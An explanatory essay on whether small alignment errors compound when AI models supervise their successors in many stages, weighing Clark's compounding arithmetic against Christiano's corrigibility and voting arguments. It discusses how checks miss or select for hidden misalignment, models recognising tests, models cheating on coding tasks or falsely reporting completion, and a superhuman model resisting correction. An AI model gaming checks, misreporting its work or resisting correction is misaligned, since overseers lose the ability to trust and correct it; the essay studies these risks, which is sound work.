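# Do small alignment errors accumulate when AI systems are supervised in many short stages?

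## Training and checking AI systems in stages

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned when it has a lasting tendency to pursue something else. A standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Burns and colleagues did not measure how human judgement declines as the work gets harder, but their argument is difficult to dispute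 in such an extreme case.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls tasks of this kind "beyond human scale" and gives examples that include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. One could wait to see how the model's decisions turn out, but a city comparing two designs for a transit system may have to wait ten years for each data point. One could also train on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

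Supervision in stages is an attempt to avoid both problems. People start with a model they can judge and use it to help train and examine a slightly more capable one. Once they are satisfied with the new model, they use it to help with the next. Each round is a stage, and a chain is a sequence of stages from a first trusted supervisor to the model people want. No supervisor has to judge a model far more capable than itself. But confidence in the last model depends on every model before it, so it matters a great deal whether small faults add up along the way.

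### One round of amplification and distillation

The best-known scheme of this kind alternates two operations. Amplification makes a supervisor more capable by giving it many copies of a model, more time or other help. Distillation trains one faster model to imitate the amplified supervisor's output. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) compares the two operations to the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A slow search used a neural network to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then learned to predict the search's result. Christiano and colleagues have no outside standard like the rules of Go, which determine who has won, so the goal is defined only by how a human breaks up questions and combines the answers.

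Take the two transit designs again. One round in the version of Christiano and colleagues goes like this:

1. A human receives the question of which design is better and picks out a smaller question, such as what each would cost to build.
2. A copy of the current model, X, answers it. The human puts further subquestions to X (which routes each design serves, what could go wrong), combines the answers into a verdict, and the system stores the whole exchange.
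3. A separate model learns from these records to imitate the human's part, because training needs far more examples than a person could work through.
4. The imitator and X together answer a large number of questions, and X trains on the results until it can give directly the answer that the group would have reached.

The improved X then assists the human with harder questions. At first X answers at random, so the human effectively works alone and X learns only the simplest answers. Once X can supply those, the human does slightly better, and X learns from the better answers. X can still learn from an inefficient group, such as ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

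Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Their model, X, learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real questions in the same way. The experiments also did not test for misalignment.

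In these experiments the four steps ran in parallel, so the supervisor grew stronger continuously and there were no clear breaks between stages. Cotra describes a version that has them. A first model learns to do a personal assistant's work as a human would. The human then delegates to many copies of it, one to schedule meetings, another to order lunch, another to balance the budget. This larger team trains the second model, and the process repeats. Each break gives someone a chance to stop and inspect the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the amplified overseer examines the model whenever the model changes. The number of stages therefore depends partly on how often people choose to pause.

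### One round of weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model trains on labels or judgements from a weaker one, without amplification, in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model. To run a round, Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers, which makes it the weak supervisor. The small model labels a new set of examples, making some mistakes, and they fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives a performance ceiling for comparison. This last step is possible only in an experiment, because nobody would have the correct answers for a model beyond human ability.

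A student model might outperform its supervisor because a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge. If it can write complicated code, it probably also represents in some form whether the code follows the instructions, and the supervisor's labels only have to bring that out. But training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, so it may instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues found that students generally outperformed their supervisors but also copied some of their mistakes.

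The capability gap is how much more capable the supervised model is than its supervisor. Amplification is meant to close this gap before training begins, while weak-to-strong training leaves it open and relies on the supervised model to overcome it. Bootstrapping splits a wide gap into smaller ones. The first model labels data for a somewhat larger second model, the second labels data for a third, and so on up to the target. When Burns and colleagues tried this with two intermediate model sizes, it helped on some tasks but not others.

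### Where a misalignment can enter

Errors can enter through the supervisor's judgement. Whoever combines the answers about a transit system has to decide whose travel time counts and how much risk is tolerable. They can decide badly or trust a subanswer nobody examined. The team may go wrong even when each member is sound. Cotra lists as a separate condition that calling an aligned model many times must not itself produce misaligned behaviour. People can check this part of a stage by reading the stored exchanges, or by having a second team independently answer a sample of the same questions.

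Distillation is harder to inspect. Training discards the breakdown into subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues note that the finished model may solve a task in a totally different way from the team it imitated. So a sensible record of the team's reasoning is weak evidence about how the model reasons. People can put new questions to both and study the cases where the answers differ, but this may miss a model that gives the same answers for other reasons.

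Another thing to check is generalisation, or how the new model behaves on questions unlike those it trained on. In amplification, the training questions have to cover all the subquestions that will come up as well as the questions people care about. Weak-to-strong training aims for the student to generalise beyond its supervisor's labels. When the two disagree, the student may be right or may have learned a different aim, and the supervisor is by assumption poorly placed to tell which. Checking generalisation means testing the model on unfamiliar and deliberately difficult cases.

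All these checks are most useful at the end of a stage, before the new model becomes a supervisor, because after that its faults can affect the next model.

The word "error" can refer to a fault in a single answer, in a model, or in a supervisor. If a coding model miscounts and reports that 40 tests passed when 39 did, the error is in a single answer, and the next report may be correct. If the model reports success whenever it expects nobody to rerun the tests, it has a lasting misalignment, even though most of its reports may be true. If whoever grades the next model rewards reports of success without looking at the tests, the fault is in the supervisor. That fault may come from a misaligned model in the supervising role, but it may just as easily come from an innocent gap in the instructions that people wrote. Either way, it will affect every later stage until somebody repairs it.

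Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the amplified system needed several correct subanswers to answer a deeper question, so it was slightly less accurate on those questions than X was on questions one level below. Errors in answers compounded there, but it does not follow that a misaligned disposition would grow from one model to the next. A supervisor's mistakes also may not cancel out over many examples. Burns and colleagues stress that a weak supervisor's errors are much harder to deal with than uniform random noise, and a student can learn a systematic error as readily as a correct rule.

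### A chain of four stages

Suppose, for illustration, that people can reliably judge a model on tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and they want a model they can trust on tasks that take sixteen hours. They get there in four stages, doubling the task length at each stage.

| Symbol | Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of stages in the chain | 4 |
| G | capability gap over the whole chain; G/n is the gap per stage | 4 doublings; 1 per stage |
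| p | error per stage: the probability that a stage introduces a misalignment, before any check | 10% |
| m | miss rate: the probability that a check fails to find a misalignment that is there | 20% |
| H | review budget: the total skilled human time for checks over the whole chain | 400 hours; 100 per stage |
| r | carry-over factor: the share of an existing misalignment that the next model inherits | 0.5, 1 or 1.5 |

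At each stage, the probability that a new misalignment arises and the check misses it is p × m, or 2%. If the stages are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in four stages is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

Later checks can catch misalignments that earlier ones missed, but how much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose each misalignment passes undiminished to the next model (r = 1) and people remove whatever they find. If each check has an independent 80% chance of catching a misalignment, one from the first stage has to escape four checks, and the probability that the final model has any misalignment falls to about 2.5%. If all four checks instead miss the same misalignments, the probability stays at 7.8%.

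The size of the error in later models depends on the carry-over factor, r. Suppose the first model misreports its failures in 8% of the cases where it could get away with it, and no check detects this. If r = 0.5, the rate halves at each handover, and the fourth model misreports in 1% of such cases. The fourth model's rate is still 8% if r = 1, and reaches 27% if r = 1.5.

More stages mean a smaller gap per stage, which presumably lowers p. But spreading the same 400 hours over forty stages leaves ten hours for each. That reduces check depth, the amount of skilled time and the number of methods used to examine one model, so m will probably rise. Human attention is already scarce in AI development. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes human code review as a new bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry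 level tech jobs?*, a study of Anthropic's staff found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Code review differs from checking a model for misalignment, but both require skilled people's time.

### AI's part in building its successors in 2026

The question is practical because models already do much of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's later filing for a stock market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90%. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes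 that the filing doesn't define "contribution" and that the figure comes from internal records no third party has verified. More relevant to a chain of supervisors, Claude also generates training data and carries out automated evaluations and safety audits, according to the filing. People still direct the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure. *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI could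 not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic says one possible future is that today's rare misalignments compound as models build their successors.

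## The case that many quickly checked stages add up to failure

The simplest argument against a long chain of stages is that small errors compound. In a May 2026 essay about AI systems that train their own successors, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines that each generation of models aligns the next with a method that is 99.9% accurate (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). By Clark's figures, accuracy falls to 95.12% after 50 generations and 60.5% after 500. He argues that "things can go wrong quite quickly" unless the method is perfect and some theory explains why it will stay accurate with smarter systems.

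### Clark's calculation

If each generation goes wrong with probability f, the chance that n generations all go right is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.001, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.951 for 50 generations and 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.606 for 500, so Clark's last figure should be 60.6%. In the four-stage example, f was p × m, or 2%.

When the error rate per generation, f, is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × f, where n is the number of generations. An error rate of 1% over 50 generations does about as much damage as 0.1% over 500. Clark offers the 0.1% as an example, not a measurement, so the calculation shows how risk grows with n but not how large the risk is.

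Clark counts generations that keep becoming more capable, whereas someone planning a chain usually has a fixed target and wants to know how many stages to use to reach it. Doubling the number of stages, n, halves the gap each stage has to cover. If that also halves the error per stage, f, then n × f stays the same and the extra stages do no harm. The case against many stages therefore also requires f to fall more slowly than n rises.

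Hurried checks could make many short stages riskier than a few long ones. In the four-stage example, the chance of at least one undetected misalignment was 7.8%. Suppose people split the same climb into forty stages, and p falls from 10% to 1%. If the checks stay as good as before, the risk is still about 7.7%. But each check now gets ten hours instead of a hundred. If that raises the miss rate from 20% to 60%, the risk is 21%.

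### Anthropic's warning

In June 2026 Anthropic issued a similar warning as a company. It concerns a scenario, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. Today's rare misalignments could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic treats this scenario as one of three possible futures and applies the warning only to it.

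That sentence contains two claims. Misalignment becoming more frequent means that faults accumulate or grow from one model to the next, and its becoming less understood means that the checks get worse at the same time. Anthropic gives no probability for either claim, and it also describes a hopeful possibility in which models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they can't find any. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which of these is happening, in which case a chain that is going wrong could look much like one that is going well.

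Clark wrote the Anthropic post with a colleague, Marina Favaro, so the two warnings shouldn't count as independent testimony.

### Why checks may get thinner

The amount of work to review could grow much faster than the number of people who can review it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates the possible gap. Ten thousand AI systems doing research, each producing about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly a word long) per second, would write around 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 10⁸ words a day, averaged over the week. Even if they did nothing but read, they would see about one ten-thousandth of the output.

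Lermen then assumes that the number of AI researchers grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. Nearly seven doublings in four years would multiply their number by more than 100. By September 2030, the thousand readers would see slightly less than one part in a million.

This is a rough estimate, and reviewers can sample the record instead of reading all of it. A random sample of one passage in ten thousand has a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs 30,000 times, but only a 1% chance of including one that occurs 100 times. Sampling is therefore likely to miss rare faults, and a few altered training examples or one weakened test might be enough to affect the next model. However, Lermen's figures concern the research that goes into a model. People can also examine the finished model directly, and the length of the research record doesn't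 limit that check.

AI systems could summarise the work for human readers, but Lermen objects that this requires a reliable, aligned AI overseer, which alignment research is still trying to produce. Programs that monitor a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness, because models do not always write down the reasoning they use, and future models may reason in a form that people cannot read.

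People may also become complacent. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation showing that people stop double-checking after the first few rounds go well. A chain of stages seems especially likely to cause this. The early models are the weakest and easiest to check, so people get used to finding nothing wrong before they reach the models that matter most.

Developers also face commercial pressure. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes Anthropic staff trying to work out how to get out of the way of AI systems, because people often slow the systems down. Lermen expects automation to help capability research more than alignment research, since coding benchmarks give a clear score and honesty is much harder to measure. If so, new models would arrive faster while the methods for checking them improved more slowly.

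### Hidden error amplification

An older objection applies to amplification even when nobody is in a hurry. Hidden error amplification is the idea that errors too small to detect can corrupt the supervisor whose job is to detect the next ones. The argument grants the scheme a great deal. The human overseer makes no mistakes, experts give the process plenty of time, and several copies of the model vote on each answer so that the majority can overrule an occasional slip. The trouble develops as follows:

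1. During distillation, the new model never sees the memories and background knowledge that the human drew on, so it learns a slightly wrong account of why the human made each decision.
2. Neither the human nor an aligned copy of the model can see the difference, and the new model joins the next team.
3. The team contains thousands of copies, and the error turns up in many of their subanswers in different forms.
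4. The next model learns from those answers and adds a small distortion of its own.
5. The copies that should notice the new distortion already share the old one. Their votes keep each model close to its predecessor, but not to the human at the start of the chain.

A human can't easily keep errors from accumulating by checking the team's work. If one person can verify everything the team produces, the team can't be much more capable than that person, but if nobody can, some errors will get through.

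The last step seems the most serious. If three copies each make a certain error 1% of the time, and they err independently, a majority gets the answer wrong only 0.03% of the time. But if they all learned the same error, they make it together, so the vote is unanimous and the error rate stays at 1%.

It is less clear that the error will grow quickly. A thousand copies that each get 1% of their answers wrong will give many more wrong answers than one copy, but the share of wrong answers is still 1%. The share rises when one answer depends on many others, as it did in the toy experiments with amplification. A verdict that needs 20 correct subanswers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, will rest on at least one wrong subanswer 18% of the time. Whether people can organise the work so that such errors cancel out or are noticed depends partly on the task.

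On this account, the model drifts in something like a random walk with very small steps. The typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so after 50 stages the model would be about seven step lengths away. If every step went in the same direction, it would be 50 step lengths away. Drift in one direction is a real concern here because the records may lack the same kinds of human background knowledge at every stage.

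### What passing a check selects for

A check affects which misalignments survive as well as how many. Suppose that 90 out of 100 candidate models are aligned. Five have a misalignment that a certain check finds 95% of the time, and the other five have one that it finds 10% of the time. Developers discard every model that fails, and no aligned model fails by accident. On average, about 95 models remain, and just under five of them are misaligned. The check has cut the misaligned share from 10% to 5%, but about 95% of the surviving misalignments are of the kind it rarely finds, so running it again at the next stage will remove few of them.

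Training a model to pass the check is worse. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the difference with two attempts to find a French speaker. In one, the first person to translate a phrase does speak French. In the other, a poster promises a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French, and a passer-by who speaks no French gets the translation from ChatGPT. Advertising the reward made passing the test much weaker evidence of speaking French.

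Using a check only to approve models avoids that problem, though people may still learn very little from a weak check. In a pessimistic case from the same post, only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

In practice it may be hard to keep approval separate from training. When a model fails a check, its developers change the training and try again. The change that lets the next model pass may have removed the misalignment or only the evidence of it. If developers do this at enough stages, the check becomes a training target, even if nobody put it in the training code.

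In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply a related argument to successive generations of AI agents that do research, where each generation helps produce the evidence that the next is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Even so, training on human approval rewards research that looks correct to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones those reviewers are least likely to catch.

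Reviewers may also not think to look for some of these errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And if agents invent a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw will affect all later research that uses it as a target.

Some evidence suggests that current models produce misleading work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. These figures describe individual models, so they are evidence of faults that could be passed on, but they don't show that any errors have compounded.

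Bowkis and colleagues argue that badly flawed research could survive extensive human checks. If they are right, haste is only part of the problem, and a chain with a few slow stages would also be at risk.

### Testing the assumptions

Clark's calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant, that generations fail independently, that each one either succeeds or fails completely, and that nobody repairs a failure later. The table starts from his 0.1% error rate, changes one assumption at a time, and gives the chance that the last model is misaligned.

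| Assumption | After 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's assumptions | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| The error rate doubles every 10 generations | 26.8% | 100% |
| The error rate halves every 10 generations | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| One shared cause accounts for the whole 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Each later generation has a 10% chance of repairing a misalignment | 1.0% | 1.0% |

There are good reasons to expect the error rate to rise. Clark warns that current techniques may break once models are much smarter than their supervisors, and Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable models to have more ways of being misaligned. The rate could also fall if aligned models help to improve the methods and repair errors. If it keeps halving, the total risk stays at about 2% however long the chain becomes. The trend therefore matters at least as much as the starting rate, and Clark's example gives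 no evidence about the trend.

For a given error rate, independent failures are close to the worst case. The chance of at least one failure over 50 generations is 4.9% if failures are independent, and it cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 5%. Failures with a common cause tend to occur together, which makes avoiding all of them more likely. In the extreme case, the outcome of the first stage determines the outcome of every later one, and the risk does not grow with the number of stages.

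A shared cause could be far more likely than 0.1%. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. Together they look like strong evidence, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may be worth little more than one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every check in a chain depends on a mistake like this, plus an independent risk of 0.1% per stage. The total risk is 10.1% for one stage, 10.4% for five and 14.4% for fifty. Going from fifty stages to five would therefore reduce the risk by only about four percentage points. Adding a check that doesn't depend on the same theory would be more useful.

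A shared cause of failure can also have no effect for a long time. For example, a set of safety results might hold only while models are unable to manipulate their own training, and those results would all fail together once a model learned how. The danger then depends on how capable the models become, so a chain of five stages would face it just as a longer chain would if both reached the same capability.

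**All-or-nothing failure.** "99.9% accurate" might instead mean that a model behaves well in 99.9% of cases. If each generation keeps all its predecessor's faults and misbehaves in 0.1% of the remaining cases, the fiftieth will misbehave in 4.9% of cases. This gradual growth is easier to detect. A check of 100 random cases has about a 10% chance of catching the first model misbehaving and a 99% chance of catching the fiftieth.

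That only works if the model behaves the same way when people test it. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, where measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised a test in about 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. The kind of misbehaviour also matters, because miscounting passing tests in 4.9% of cases is a nuisance, whereas disabling monitoring even once might cause serious harm.

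Repairing misalignment in later generations greatly lowers the risk, even if the repair is unreliable. If each generation has a 10% chance of correcting an existing misalignment, the risk levels off at about 1%. With a 1% chance, it levels off at about 9%, still far below Clark's 39% after 500 generations.

But people can repair a mistake only if they survive it and are still able to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment with physics, where scientists could believe in a luminiferous aether for decades and then abandon it after better experiments. An overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Lermen adds that a strongly superhuman model might resist correction, so people could no longer rely on retraining it or going back to an earlier model. Repair may therefore work well early in a chain and fail near the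 end. Clark's arithmetic best fits failures that can't be repaired, because one such failure is enough to make the whole chain fail.

A shared cause makes repair harder too, since later checks add nothing if they all miss the same misalignments.

### How many stages are realistic?

Recent releases give a rough idea of the pace. Clark lists the results of a recurring Anthropic test for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Mythos Preview (April 2026). The intervals are six, three and two months, or 3.7 months on average. They got shorter, but three intervals aren't enough to establish a trend.

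| Pace | Time per generation | 50 generations | 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three intervals | 3.7 months | 15 years | 153 years |
| Ten times that pace | 11 days | 18 months | 15 years |

At the shortest of the three intervals, two months, 50 generations would take a little over eight years, or ten months if development were ten times faster. Fifty generations is therefore easier to imagine than 500, and Clark's figure for 500 is hard to connect to any near-term plan unless development becomes much faster.

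A release is not the same as a stage, however. A model can start supervising its successor without any public release. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, the month before its release. Counting releases can also overstate the number of steps up in capability. Anthropic released both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, but describes Mythos Preview as its best model that month, so there may have been only one step up. People also still direct the work, so none of these releases was a generation in the sense of Clark's essay, where a model trains its successor autonomously.

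The number of stages could therefore be smaller or much larger than the number of releases. If a developer went through ten internal handovers for each release, 50 stages would take only 18 months at the current release pace, and outsiders might see five new models in that time.

Whether development could speed up tenfold is a separate dispute. Clark sees about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model can autonomously train its successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a reply from the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who expects models to take over junior research work but not the taste and creativity needed for a long-term research agenda. If people have to supply those, they will limit the pace.

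In Lermen's simplest growth model, the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability, dC/dt = kC, so capability doubles at regular intervals of (ln 2)/k. If each generation doubles capability, the hundredth takes as long as the first. Generations can arrive ten times as often only if k rises tenfold or each generation improves capability by less. Smaller improvements might also carry a lower error per stage, which would offset some of the risk added by having more stages.

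If generations did arrive every eleven days, Clark's 0.1% error rate would imply a 5% chance of failure within 18 months, and a 1% error rate would imply about 40%. Developers would have eleven days to train each model, examine it and decide whether to let it supervise the next.

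## The case that many small steps are safer

With short stages, each model stays close in ability to the one that supervises it, an advantage that Clark's arithmetic leaves out. Paul Christiano, who first proposed amplification and distillation, sees this as one of the main reasons for optimism. He once remarked that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Developers then have to keep a model aligned while it becomes slightly more capable, which is presumably easier than aligning a very capable model from scratch.

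### Why a small gap helps

A supervisor that can follow a 1,000-line program will probably notice most of the errors in a 1,100-line program, but it may be unable to tell what a million-line program does. Both the error per stage and the share of errors the supervisor misses should therefore fall as the gap between what it can follow and what it has to check shrinks.

In Christiano's scheme, the supervisor is the whole amplified team of copies, which should be more capable than the model in training. Christiano explains this in his replies to a critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). Christiano also wants the team to see into the new model's reasoning, which he calls informed oversight, perhaps by sharing some of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The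 team may be able to stay ahead of a slightly better model, but probably not of a far better one.

People disagree about whether the capability gaps between successive models will stay small. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) predicts that they will widen. It argues that capabilities are growing exponentially, so each model will be further ahead of its predecessor than the last one was. A critic replied that this depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen in roughly a straight line, and an exponential curve also becomes a straight line if one plots its logarithm.

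Neither scale measures how hard a model is to supervise. It would be more useful to plant faults in each new model's work and record what share its supervisor misses. If that share rises from one generation to the next, the gaps are getting too wide, whatever the capability graphs show.

### Models that help people correct them

Christiano's second argument is about the errors that get through anyway. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people work out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. When someone presses the off button, a corrigible model switches off because that is what the person wants.

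Suppose a model has a slightly wrong idea of how much risk its users will accept. If it simply pursues that idea, it has a reason to pass it on to its successor. A corrigible model would aim for its successor to have the users' actual attitude to risk. It can do this without identifying its own mistake, because the users would want any such mistake fixed.

Christiano concludes that a model close enough to corrigible will tend to become more so. He compares a chain of such models to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because in a ravine a small step to the side leads back down. The first model only has to start somewhere inside the region from which models return to corrigibility, which he calls a basin of attraction.

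Clark's calculation treats every error as permanent. If later models repair small errors, it should count only errors large enough to knock a model out of the basin. If only one in twenty of Clark's errors were that large, the risk per generation would fall from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the risk over 500 generations would fall from 39% to about 2.5%.

The argument doesn't cover a model that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals and expects correction to serve those goals. Christiano thinks even a slight difference in goals could turn such a model into an adversary.

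Christiano expects corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn. A model doesn't need a detailed picture of human values to predict that people will object to being misled, and more capable models should predict this better. But the prediction helps only while it continues to guide the model's actions. Christiano sets aside whether it will do so in situations unlike those in training, and he concedes that learned corrigibility does not itself protect against this kind of failure.

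Hardly anyone has tested these ideas. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal, says in an interview with Robert Wiblin that his version has led to essentially no empirical work, with no benchmarks or training runs.

### Outvoting occasional errors

Reliability amplification means combining several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more often. If three independent copies are each wrong with probability q, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), or when all three are, which has probability q³. These add up to 3q² − 2q³. For q = 1%, this gives the 0.03% mentioned earlier, about 34 times lower than a single copy's error rate.

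Amplification has the opposite effect, because errors in subanswers compound. A verdict that needs ten correct subanswers, each wrong 1% of the time, is wrong 9.6% of the time. If three copies of the model vote on each subanswer, the verdict is wrong only 0.3% of the time, which is better than a single copy's 1% error rate. The table shows this process repeated over three stages, assuming that errors are independent and each new model learns the team's verdicts perfectly.

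| Error rate of the first model | After one stage | After two stages | After three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

When a verdict depends on ten subanswers, errors fade if the first model is wrong less than about 3.5% of the time, and grow if it is wrong more often. This threshold is a simple example of what "close enough" can mean. It rises to about 20% if each stage attempts less, so that a verdict depends on only two subanswers, which is a reason to prefer small steps.

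Voting is harder when a question has no single right answer, because three copies might propose three different good plans. Christiano's version therefore has the copies discuss their proposals and vote for every one they approve of, which helps only if good copies can recognise good plans. It also assumes that a bad copy is no smarter than the others, since a smarter one might persuade the others to approve a bad plan.

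The bigger weakness is that voting can't remove an error that every copy shares. If each copy is wrong on 1% of questions, and even a tenth of those errors are common to every copy, three voters are wrong about 0.12% of the time. Adding more voters can't bring the rate below 0.1%. Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably share many of their errors, and the argument about hidden error amplification depends on this.

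A personal research note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, mentions MAKER, a system that used voting to complete a million steps without an error. But MAKER could verify its steps with a deterministic test, and nobody has such a test for whether a model is aligned.

Christiano accepts the point about shared errors. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines showing ten copies of himself a clever argument for sabotaging their joint work. If it persuades one copy, it will persuade all ten. His remedy, security amplification, breaks each question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. He estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, and that they could rule out an attack among 100 million random questions by searching for harmful ones. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of that size, but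 not on a set of 10³⁰ questions.

Limiting what each member sees makes the team worse at some tasks. It would have to translate a French sentence, for example, without any member reading the whole sentence. The restriction may not work either. *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed, and $3,000 went to an objection about security amplification. A team that is useful for general questions can probably carry out any computation, so a malicious question could make the team run a harmful program even if every piece looks innocent. The restriction also makes such an attack harder to notice.

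Christiano's own list of possible dealbreakers included errors that amplification enlarges and that are hard to control. He also thought corrigibility might be incoherent or hard to learn, or that amplification might not preserve it.

### Whether a team of aligned models stays aligned

Yudkowsky's first objection is that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. Thousands of well-meaning people could each carry out a few steps of a computation by hand. If nobody understands what the whole computation does, their good intentions have no influence on its result.

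Yudkowsky applies this to a team whose members each work for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asks whether they could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by following steps that none of them understood, he sees no way for their values to guide what the team did with the result.

Christiano agrees that aligned agents can together carry out misaligned optimisation. But he argues that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so the aim is to start with weak models that are free of those pressures and combine them without adding any. He thinks the real disagreement is about how far difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces, and he suggests settling it by experiment.

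This reply describes a goal but leaves open how people would know they had reached it. Christiano's own example shows how easily a team could miss it. Someone asks the team what the user wants, then which behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions seem innocuous, but the team is now optimising for a fixed description of the user's values instead of deferring to the user, and smaller steps would not prevent this.

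### Imperfect copies

The second objection concerns distillation. Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He doubts that anyone can make one, and asks how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse.

Whether an imperfect copy is safe depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would probably be safe. A copy that merely passed for human in conversation could have any property that people fail to detect. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else.

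Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he never relied on it. He hopes that imperfect copies will make plenty of ordinary mistakes without ever working towards a harmful goal. He relies on informed oversight and on training methods that prevent rare but catastrophic behaviour to achieve this. He says that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. His case for small steps therefore depends on checks that can find hidden properties. A small gap makes such checks easier but doesn't guarantee that they exist.

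Yudkowsky also argues that the first step can't be small, because a system able to imitate people well enough would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano answers that the first model can be subhuman, much like the systems that already existed. Later developments seem to favour Christiano. Language models now imitate a great deal of human writing and reasoning, and even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most of them as pretty well aligned. But some models cheat on impossible coding tasks, so being pretty well aligned may not be enough for a first supervisor.

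### What a stage is supposed to preserve

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, questions whether it makes sense to speak of preserving alignment at all. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (Armstrong, 2018), he points out that a model may be aligned only because it can do so little. A spam filter is harmless while it can only sort messages, but we can't infer from this how it would behave if it controlled who could send them.

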